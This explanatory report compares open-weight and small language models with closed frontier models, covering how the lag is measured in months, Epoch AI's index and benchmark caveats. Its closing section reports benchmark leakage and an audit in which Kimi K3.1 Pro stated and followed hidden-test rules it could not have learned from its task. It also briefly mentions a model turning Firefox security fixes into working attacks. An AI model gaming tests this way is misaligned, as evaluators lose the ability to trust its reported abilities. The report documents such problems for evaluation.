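# How Far Open-Weight and Small AI Models Trail the Frontier

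## The models being compared

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The companies behind them keep the models on their own machines and sell access over the internet. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models as files that anyone with a powerful enough computer can download and run. So far, the downloadable models have reached each level of ability some months after the best of the others did. The length of the delay depends a good deal on which models are compared.

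### Basic vocabulary

A model consists mainly of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that the developer adjusts during training to improve its predictions. The largest models have trillions of parameters. Input and output text is divided into tokens, each about the size of a short word or part of a longer one, and companies charge by the token.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, picking up grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training procedure shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a downloadable model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, illustrates how much reinforcement learning can add. It is the older Kimi K3 with far more of this training, and Moonshot reports on its Kimi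 blog that the score on its own test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in all stages of training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a model carries out jobs at a computer's command line, and automatic tests check the results. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on this benchmark when Moonshot ran it, and 63.3% when Amazon (2026) ran it for comparison with its own model. A two-point lead over a rival can therefore be due to a difference in who ran the test.

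### Open-weight, closed and open source

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code used to train it. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sets a somewhat stricter standard for open weights. The developer must supply the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. The paper defines a closed model as a whole system that takes in text, processes it through a hidden procedure and outputs text. That procedure may include web search, filters and hidden instructions as well as the language model. Someone who compares Claude in a browser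 with a downloaded copy of Kimi is therefore comparing a finished product with a bare model, and some of the difference may come from the product's other components.

Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. With open-source software, anyone can read the code, rebuild the program from it and use it for any purpose. A weights file is more like a finished program without its source code. Its owner can run and alter it, but cannot rebuild it without the training data and training code, which most developers don't release. Michaelov and colleagues note that some research into a model's inner workings requires this unreleased material.

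Licences can add conditions too. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a company that offers K3.1 Pro to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products with over 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must show the model's name in their interface. Amazon's licence for Ergo, its open-weight model released in December 2026, allows commercial use, modification and redistribution but binds users to an acceptable-use policy, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. These terms will affect few small users, but they are restrictions that open-source software does not carry.

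### Three gaps that people confuse

"Behind the frontier" can mean at least three things, and people often quote a figure for one as if it applied to another. From here on, "the frontier" means the best publicly available performance at a given date.

Open-weight and closed models differ in who holds the model and need not differ in size, since the strongest open-weight models are also very large. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that K3.1 Pro, the open-weight leader on December 3, matched a level that a closed model had reached about three months earlier.

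Small models can run on modest hardware, such as a single personal computer, but are less capable than large ones. Among closed models, the trade-off is between ability and price. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra for demanding work and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday use at a quarter of the price. The price suggests that Sol is the smaller model, but OpenAI does not publish parameter counts. A newer, cheaper model can also overtake an older, more expensive one. According to Monitorul de Galati's *Google lansează Gemini 4, o familie de patru modele AI*, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, built for speed and efficiency, scored 51 on a widely used index, while Gemini 4 Argon, presented six weeks earlier as the company's main model, scored 50. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models that fit on consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year or less.

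The last gap is between a developer's released models and its internal ones, which it has trained and may be using but has not released. Outsiders mostly hear of internal models afterwards. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2, it said that a team of 1,000 agents running on the model had rewritten the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a computer-checkable form in 30 hours. An earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Raschka likewise cautions about his own figures that the closed laboratories may have reached the scores in question earlier, with private models.

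Some models fall between these categories. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but only organisations that Anthropic has verified can use Mythos. Only Fable therefore counts towards the public frontier.

Release dates are similarly ambiguous. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) and opened it to everyone on October 13. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on its own service on October 23 and released the weights on November 4, so its flagship open model was closed for the first twelve days. A twelve-day difference hardly matters when the lag being measured is a year, but it matters a lot when the lag is two or three months.

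For someone with one ordinary graphics card, the gaps add up. A model that runs on that card trails the big open-weight models, which trail the closed models on sale, which may trail the models their developers run internally.

### The leading models in early December 2026

Most of the closed models compared here were released in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and Google released Gemini 4 Carbon to developers, businesses and consumers a day later (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on November 17 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, put Fable 5.2 at 65, GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, Google's mid-priced Gemini 4 Neon at 61 and Carbon at 60 (Jagran Josh, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon*).

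GPT-6 Astra and Argon still appear in many comparisons but are no longer top models. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the most intelligent model in the world in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* on September 22, but released Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, eight weeks later. Google removed Argon from the Gemini app's menu in November. These changes affect how to read open-weight developers' claims. Moonshot reported in its announcement that K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Amazon still used the older Astra for its OpenAI comparison two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Both comparisons may be accurate, but neither includes OpenAI's current best model.

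Among open-weight models, Raschka ranks K3.1 Pro first overall and Ergo first among American ones. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that K3.1 Pro is on Hugging Face, where most developers post their models. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in mid-October, before the K3.1 Pro weights came out. Amazon's comparison also includes Mistral Large 4, Muse Spark Open, Inkling 2 Small and Nemotron 3 Ultra, all behind K3.1 Pro on nearly every test. It leaves out DeepSeek, which Business Standard names alongside Moonshot as a main Chinese competitor.

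| Model | Developer | Kind | Publicly available from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | closed | November 9, 2026 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | closed | November 17, 2026 | Rojas |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | closed | November 10, 2026 | Kavukcuoglu |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | closed, mid-priced | November 18, 2026 | Jagran Josh |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | closed, cheaper | November 17, 2026 | Rojas |
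| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | closed, cheaper | November 12, 2026 | Monitorul de Galati |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | open-weight | November 4, 2026 (weights) | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | open-weight | December 1, 2026 | Amazon |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | open-weight | by mid-October 2026 | Epoch AI |

Not all closed models are American, and not all open-weight models are Chinese. Ergo is one exception. Another is Qwen4-Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba launched on November 16 but does not offer for download, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

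### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Anyone may download Kimi K3, but very few people own a machine that can run it. The model has 2.8 trillion total parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Each parameter takes up between half a byte and two bytes, depending on how coarsely the developer rounds the numbers. At half a byte each, the weights come to 1.4 terabytes, but developers usually store some parts more precisely, so the files would realistically be about 1.5 terabytes. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take more than forty of them just to hold the model.

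K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with further training, uses only about 104 billion of its parameters, less than 4%, for any one token. It has a mixture-of-experts design, in which much of the network is split into parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. In Ergo, each layer has 256 such blocks and uses eight at a time, plus one that is always on. The design greatly reduces arithmetic but saves no storage, because the next token may need different blocks, so all of them must stay accessible.

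Ergo has 1.1 trillion total parameters, and Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* gives its minimum hardware as four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre processors for the most compressed version and sixteen for the full one. K3 is about two and a half times as large. If the requirement grows in proportion, K3's compressed version would need roughly ten processors, which a company or university can afford but a household cannot.

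Most people who use K3 therefore use it through somebody else's service, as they do ChatGPT. The open weights still matter to them because any firm with the hardware can host the model, so a customer who dislikes one host can move to another. Anyone can download the strongest open-weight models, but not everyone has the hardware to run them.

### Why the lag matters

Price is the most immediate reason. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. K3.1 Pro costs $2 and $10 on Moonshot's service, and Ergo costs $1 and $3 on Amazon's. A buyer who can accept a model a few months behind the frontier pays a quarter of the price or less. But the saving is smaller compared with the closed companies' cheaper models. GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, costs the same as K3.1 Pro.

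Open-weight models also give users more control. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports that OpenAI will retire GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on December 23, despite loud complaints from people who prefer it. A downloaded model stays the same for as long as its owner keeps the files. A supplier can also change a closed model without changing its name. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's performance shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Companies with sensitive data have another reason to choose a downloadable model, because a model on their own machines sends nothing to a supplier.

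Governments and companies use the lag to judge who is ahead. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios after K3's launch that it was "a U.S. versus China question". Amazon moved into open weights partly because Chinese developers have led that part of the market. Raschka estimates that Ergo is still about three months behind K3.1 Pro.

The last reason is misuse. Anthropic can block a dangerous request to Fable 5.2 because the request passes through its own machines. A developer that has released its weights has no such control and cannot take the files back. It can limit what the model learns beforehand, and Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro. The effect looks modest. According to Moonshot's own figures in Metro Libre, the released model solves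 81% of the problems on a hard cybersecurity benchmark, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox, whose developers publish security fixes in their code before the update reaches users. For six releases, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

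## How to measure the lag in months

Buyers, governments and security teams all want the lag as a number of months, but published estimates vary widely. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, careful analysts have estimated lags of 71 days, 16 months and zero. The estimates differ because the analysts compared it with three different closed models, and one of the analysts also allowed for measurement error.

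### The basic procedure

Measuring the lag requires a scale on which both closed and open-weight models have scores. A single benchmark will do, provided the same people tested every model on it in the same way. Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, estimates that a benchmark stays useful for one to three years, after which the best models all score near the maximum and can no longer be told apart. Comparisons over a longer period therefore need an index that combines many benchmarks.

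The next step is to list closed and open-weight models separately by release date, and to keep only the models that beat every earlier one on their own list. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) covers 324 open models, of which only 23 set a record when they came out. On a graph, the record-holders on each list form a staircase that rises only when someone releases a better model.

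The next step is to choose thresholds, the fixed scores at which to compare the two staircases. On a single benchmark, they might be 5 percentage points apart. On an index, the usual threshold is the open-weight model's own score. A threshold crossing is the first date on which a model of one kind, closed or open-weight, reaches a threshold. The lag is the time from the closed crossing to the open-weight one.

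Raschka followed this procedure in his count of December 3, 2026. He used the Progress Index v1, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models released years apart. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on it. The first closed model to score at least 337 was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, so the lag was 64 days.

That lag grows by one day every day, because the open-weight record stays at 337 until somebody releases a better open-weight model. By December 3, the same calculation gave 93 days. Amazon Ergo scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached in June, so it was 175 days behind at its release and 177 days behind two days later. Plotted over time, the lag forms a sawtooth that drops whenever a better open-weight model appears. Lags measured on release days are the low points, so an average over every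 day of a period will normally be higher.

### Lag and score gap

The score gap is the difference in score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same day. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, so the gap to K3.1 Pro was 31 points. On the graph of the two staircases, the score gap is the vertical distance between them and the lag is the horizontal distance. If F(t) is the best closed score on day t, and G(t) the best open-weight score, then:

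score gap on day t = F(t) − G(t)

lag on day t = t − (the first day on which F reached G(t))

The score gap can widen sharply while the lag barely changes. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, the score gap widened overnight, but the lag grew by only one day, to 69 days, because a new closed model does not change the date on which an older one passed 337.

A score gap is easier to obtain because it needs no historical data, but it is hard to interpret. In early 2025, Epoch AI compared o1, a closed OpenAI model, with Phi-4, the best downloadable model in its tests at the time. The gap between the same two models was 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and 29 points on MATH Level 5, which has hard competition problems, with Phi-4 behind on both. Neither gap can be converted into months without knowing when earlier closed models passed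 Phi-4's scores.

The procedure above looks backward from today's best open-weight model to when closed models were at that level. People who plan ahead usually want to know how long it will take an open-weight model to match today's best closed model. For Fable 5.2, 24 days had passed without a match by December 3, so we know only that the lag at that level will be more than 24 days.

Averaging the time that open-weight models took to match each closed model of the past two years can make the lag seem to shrink towards the present even if nothing has changed. Closed models that nobody has matched yet drop out of the average, so the only recent ones left are those that were matched quickly. Dating each delay by the release of the open-weight model avoids this. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. By this convention, the 130 days between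 them are the lag as of January 2025, and they don't show how long the next match will take.

### Why one model can have several lags

Raschka's figure of 130 days depends on his scale. o1-preview was the first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering, and R1 was the first strong open-weight one. R1 matched o1-preview on the Progress Index. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used different tests, on which R1 was still 12.1 points behind. DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code, no open-weight model had caught up with o1 after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 analysis.

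Even on one scale, the lag also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on July 23, 2024. Raschka's figure of 71 days counts from May 13, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, the first closed model to match Llama's score. The 16-month figure, from an Epoch AI report that TIME covered in 2024, counts from the release of the first version of GPT-4 in March 2023.

Llama 3.1 405B passed many levels at once, each with its own delay. Closed models had passed the lower levels long before and the higher ones only recently, so a new model's own score always gives the shortest delay of all the levels it crosses. The 16-month figure also holds only if no other open-weight model had matched GPT-4 earlier. In October 2025, Epoch AI judged that DeepSeek-V2 had matched it about 14 months after GPT-4's release, before Llama 3.1 405B came out.

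The third answer, no lag at all, comes from the same Epoch AI analysis. It rated Llama 3.1 405B on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. The two scored 128 and 130, and Epoch AI attributed the difference to noise.

People choosing a model will mostly want the lag at that model's own score. The time from when a closed model first reached a fixed level until an open-weight model matched it is more useful for knowing how long a particular ability stayed out of reach for people without access to closed models. Open-weight models took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level.

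### Item response theory

An index that covers several years has to compare models that were never given the same test. Examination boards have a similar problem when pupils sit papers of different difficulty. Item response theory, a statistical method for solving it, estimates the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from who got which questions right.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same idea to AI models. Classical item response theory deals with single questions. Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as one item, so that they can work from published percentages. Their formula is:

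score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When capability and difficulty are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is high when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard.

In the paper, the GPT-4 of March 2023 has an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. WinoGrande, an older benchmark of common-sense puzzles, sets the zero point of the scale, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On WinoGrande, the formula gives GPT-4 a score of σ(1.60), or 83%, and GPT-5 a score of σ(2.65), or 93%. On a hypothetical harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 would score σ(4 × −0.90), about 3%, and GPT-5 would score σ(4 × 0.15),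 about 65%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 10 percentage points on the first benchmark and 62 on the second.

The calculation also works in reverse, from scores to capabilities. If GPT-4 had taken only WinoGrande and GPT-5 only the harder test, their scores of 83% and 65% would still give capabilities of 1.60 and 2.65. Two models can therefore be compared on one scale even if they have no tests in common, provided enough other models have taken both tests to establish how much harder the second one is.

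Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes beforehand. Ho and colleagues estimated them by finding the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with a small penalty on extreme values. Many sets of values fit equally well, since adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores. To single out one set, they fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1.

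The formula assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a rough assumption. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that companies optimise for different things. A lag calculated from a general index is therefore an average over skills, and the lag in a single skill can differ considerably from it. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity and at about 7 months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, both longer than its general estimate.

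### How Epoch AI arrives at four months

Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now draws on 41 benchmarks. It rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, and it leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark results. The scale is linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150, according to Epoch AI's guide to the index. When the index began, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete.

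In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The time since that date was that day's lag, and the four months are the average of these daily lags.

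Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI uses a bootstrap to judge whether an open-weight model is significantly behind a closed one. It repeatedly draws a new set of benchmark scores at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and refits the whole index each time. It makes a paired comparison of the two models within each redrawn set, so errors that raise or lower both cancel out. If the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the sets, Epoch AI treats it as having plausibly caught up, even if it loses in 94 out of 100.

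This rule can change the measured lag considerably. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached on November 18, 2025. Going by the scores alone, K2.6 was at least 191 days behind on May 28. Now suppose that K2.6 beat GPT-5.2 Pro, a December model with an ECI of 154.2, in just over 5% of the sets, but beat the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI released on February 5 in less than 5%. The lag on May 28 would then run from February 4 and be 113 days, so allowing less than 3 points for noise would have shortened it by 11 weeks.

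The allowance shortens the estimated lag by about two months over the whole period. Epoch AI says its estimate of four months would become six if the open-weight model's point estimate, its single most likely score, had to be strictly higher than the closed model's. So four months is close to the shortest lag the data support, and six is the better guess at the actual figure.

As a rough check, the score gap over the same months averaged 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. In separate analyses, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier has recently risen 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, 8 points is 6.4 to 6.9 months of progress, much closer to the six-month figure than the four-month one. The gap's 90% confidence interval is 7 to 11 points, or roughly five and a half to nine and a half months. This check assumes steady growth, but the frontier moves in jumps. It can therefore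 distinguish lags that differ by two months reasonably well, but not lags that differ by a few weeks.

### Estimates since 2023

Epoch AI's 2024 report found that the best open models were about a year behind, according to TIME. A year later, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of 3.5 months. Most of the drop must come from the change of method rather than from open-weight models catching up, because the later estimate covers January 2023 to October 2025, which includes the period the first report studied. The 2025 analysis measured the horizontal distance between the two staircases at each ECI level and ignored differences that were not statistically significant.

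The rise from 3.5 months in October 2025 to four in May 2026 doesn't show much either. Epoch AI calls the new gap slightly larger, but the first figure is an average over score levels and the second an average over days. Four months is also well inside the first estimate's confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

| Source | Date of estimate | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's report, in TIME | 2024 | Time for open models to match earlier closed ones | About a year; 16 months for GPT-4's level |
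| *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* | 2025 | Threshold crossings on WeirdML | Over a year for GPT-4's level; o1's level unmatched after 11 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI, average over score levels since January 2023 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, average over days since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 with the stricter rule |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1, at the open model's own score | 9.8 months in December 2024; about 2 to 3.5 months in 2026 |
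| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Time to pass the first closed model of each era | 8.5 months for reasoning models; 4.8 and 6 months for agents |
| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | Progress Index v1, at the open model's own score | On release: Llama 3.1 405B 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95, K3.1 Pro 64, Ergo 175. On December 3: K3.1 Pro 93, Ergo 177 |

Cloutier and colleagues make the clearest case that the lag is shrinking. They divide language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). They choose new benchmarks for each era because they think each benchmark is specific to its period. Within an era, they average the scores on those benchmarks and measure how long open models took to pass the first closed model. In the first era, open models did not overtake GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. In the second, they took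 8.5 months. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. The researchers conclude that the time halves with each era.

Three eras are not many to base a trend on, and the result depends on the choice of tests and models, which Cloutier and colleagues admit is subjective. The method also measures the distance to the model that opened an era and ignores how far the frontier has moved since. By the time K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on the composite score, but Cloutier and colleagues write that they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

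*How far behind is open-source AI?* also finds that the lag has narrowed, from a peak of 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus from March of that year. The lag at that point is much smaller on the ECI. In the October 2025 version of that index, DeepSeek V3 scored 132.3, between Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 (130.0) and o1-preview from September (134.6), which puts it about three and a half months behind. A trend that starts from V3 is therefore steep on the index the paper uses and nearly flat on the ECI.

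Raschka's figures for how far the leading open-weight models trailed the frontier at release are 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for the next leader, and 64 for K3.1 Pro. The lag has narrowed since DeepSeek-R1, but K3.1 Pro was only a week closer to the frontier than Llama 3.1 405B had been more than two years earlier.

Counting threshold crossings separately for each benchmark has given the opposite result. Across 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since. The 2025 WeirdML analysis fits this pattern, tentatively concluding that the gap was not shrinking. R1 came out four months after o1-preview and partly caught up, and later open-weight models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai roughly matched DeepSeek but did not surpass it.

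DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024, and R1 on January 20, 2025, so the high point of one series and the low point of the other are only 25 days apart. A trend line that starts at V3 will tend to show open-weight models catching up, while one that starts at R1 will tend to show them falling behind.

### What can distort the result

The most common problem is missing scores. An open-weight model without a score cannot set a record, so the open-weight staircase stays flat for too long and the lag looks longer than it is. Epoch AI warned of this in October 2025, when it had too few results to score two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2. The table behind its May 2026 estimate also has no ECI for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was released on April 24.

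It is hard to say how much that one model would have changed the result. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives V4 Pro the smallest lag on record, 2.2 months, because it matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 from February. But Sonnet 4.6 scores 152.6 on the ECI, slightly below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. A model with the same ECI score as Sonnet 4.6 would have been at least five months behind when V4 Pro came out.

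Missing tests of closed models have the opposite effect. If an evaluator has not tested the first closed model to reach a level, closed models seem to reach that level later than they did, and the lag looks too short. Epoch AI notes that closed laboratories do not always release their best models, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot train on. Either would make the real lag longer than Epoch AI's estimate.

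Chance also affects the measured lag, especially when the thresholds come from a single benchmark. Epoch AI's results on GPQA Diamond give Claude 3 Opus 48%, GPT-4o 49%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56% and Llama 3.1 405B 51%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first closed model to reach a 50% threshold, on June 20, 2024, and Llama followed 33 days later. But each score has a standard error of around 3 points. If Claude 3 Opus had scored 2 points higher, it would have reached the threshold on March 4, and the lag would have been 141 days.

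Such accidents do not cancel out over many thresholds. The first model to cross a threshold is more likely than the others to have had a lucky run, and the more models of one kind an evaluator tests, the earlier one of them tends to cross by luck. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, which makes the closed crossings earlier and the measured lag longer. A rule that allows for noise, like Epoch AI's, reduces this problem but favours the open-weight models.

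Finally, the scale can change. *How far behind is open-source AI?* scores models going back to 2023 on the Intelligence Index v4.1, which uses tests that were hard in 2026. The early models score so low that their order is largely noise. At one point the index ranked a small model, Solar Mini, above Llama 2 70B and other open models that were stronger at the time, so the page excludes it manually. Artificial Analysis has since moved on to version 5, which has nine evaluations. Raschka used the Progress Index because the Intelligence Index changes its tests between versions.

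ECI scores also change over time, because Epoch AI fits them all together and each new result can shift the old ones. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.6 in the October 2025 table and 142.2 in the May 2026 table, although the model itself had not changed. That 2.6-point difference equals about two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Comparing an open-weight model's score from one edition with a closed model's score from another can therefore produce an error half as large as the lag being measured.

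## Checking public scores against private tests and real use

The lags in the previous section depend on benchmark scores, which can overstate or understate a model's ability. In 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Some of that difference comes from errors that make open-weight models look better on public tests, and some from errors that make them look worse on private tests.

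### How a public score can overstate a model

Developers train models on text from the web, where the questions and answers of public benchmarks also appear. A model may therefore recall an answer it could not have worked out.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four open-weight base models, which have only been pre-trained. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the test's next questions in order, with the correct answers and a typo from the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval (short programming exercises) and 80% of GSM8K (school mathematics problems). DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

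The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 points. The correction is harsh, because a model may be able to solve some of the leaked questions without having memorised them. The check shows that some open-weight scores are inflated. We don't know whether closed models' scores are less inflated, because outsiders can't run the check on the base models behind Claude or ChatGPT, which their developers don't release.

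*Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French-English models, describes an 8-billion-parameter model that was deliberately trained on test data. This brought it level with the best models it was compared with, though not far past them. Its scores also rose on some tests left out of its training data, by up to 17 points on one of them. A good score on a second public test is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the first.

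A developer can also tune a model to a test without training on its questions, by training on similar tasks and keeping whatever raises the score. MaxxBench tests for this by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The paper tested no closed models, and some of the altered tasks may simply be harder, so nobody can convert these drops into months of lag.

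The evidence is more specific for Terminal-Bench 4.0, the test on which Moonshot reported beating GPT-6 Astra. Each task has hidden tests that check the result. On 9 of 63 tasks, K3.1 Pro stated a rule from the hidden tests that it could not have learned from its instructions or the files it had opened. The older K3 did so on one task. Some of these cases could be good guesses. For example, one task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro gave the vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, which resemble those in any harmony textbook. But K3 had the same pre-training and should guess about as well. These results come from a repeat of an earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, which also found that K3.1 Pro kept following such a rule after they had edited the task to contradict it.

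New tests can lose their value within months. The company Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's tasks from scratch to keep them out of training data. In May 2026, VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported scores of 70% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Kimi K2.6, then a leading open-weight model. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small closed model, scored 39% on the older SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. By November, the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) reported DeepSWE scores of 73.9% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Open-weight models improved over those six months, but V4.1 Flash's 13-point drop on altered tasks suggests that some of the gain came from familiarity with the test.

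Scores also depend on how long a model reasons before answering. Many models let the user choose this effort setting, and developers tend to publish the score at the highest one. In DuelLab's *Kimi K2.6 tops mixed play*, a small independent comparison, K2.6 beat K2.5 by 76.8 to 49.3 at the highest setting, but K2.5 led by 70.4 to 67.2 at medium and by 63.6 to 55.7 with no extra reasoning. Someone who upgraded because of the top score and then ran K2.6 at medium effort might have ended up with a slightly worse model. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi reports that Moonshot ran all its published tests of K3 at maximum effort, and expects K3 to do somewhat better on benchmarks than in practice.

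Readers often cannot tell which settings a developer used. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complains that developers publish coding scores with very little information about the harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), prompts or sampling. He writes that in early September, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 would have looked better at agentic coding than GPT-6 on published scores alone, with Claude Fable 5.1 far behind.

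### The lag on public and private tests

The figures of 4 to 6 months and 8 to 10 months come from the 17-benchmark count in the previous section. Nine of the benchmarks are public and eight are private. Together they gave about 110 datapoints, each of which is the delay at one threshold.

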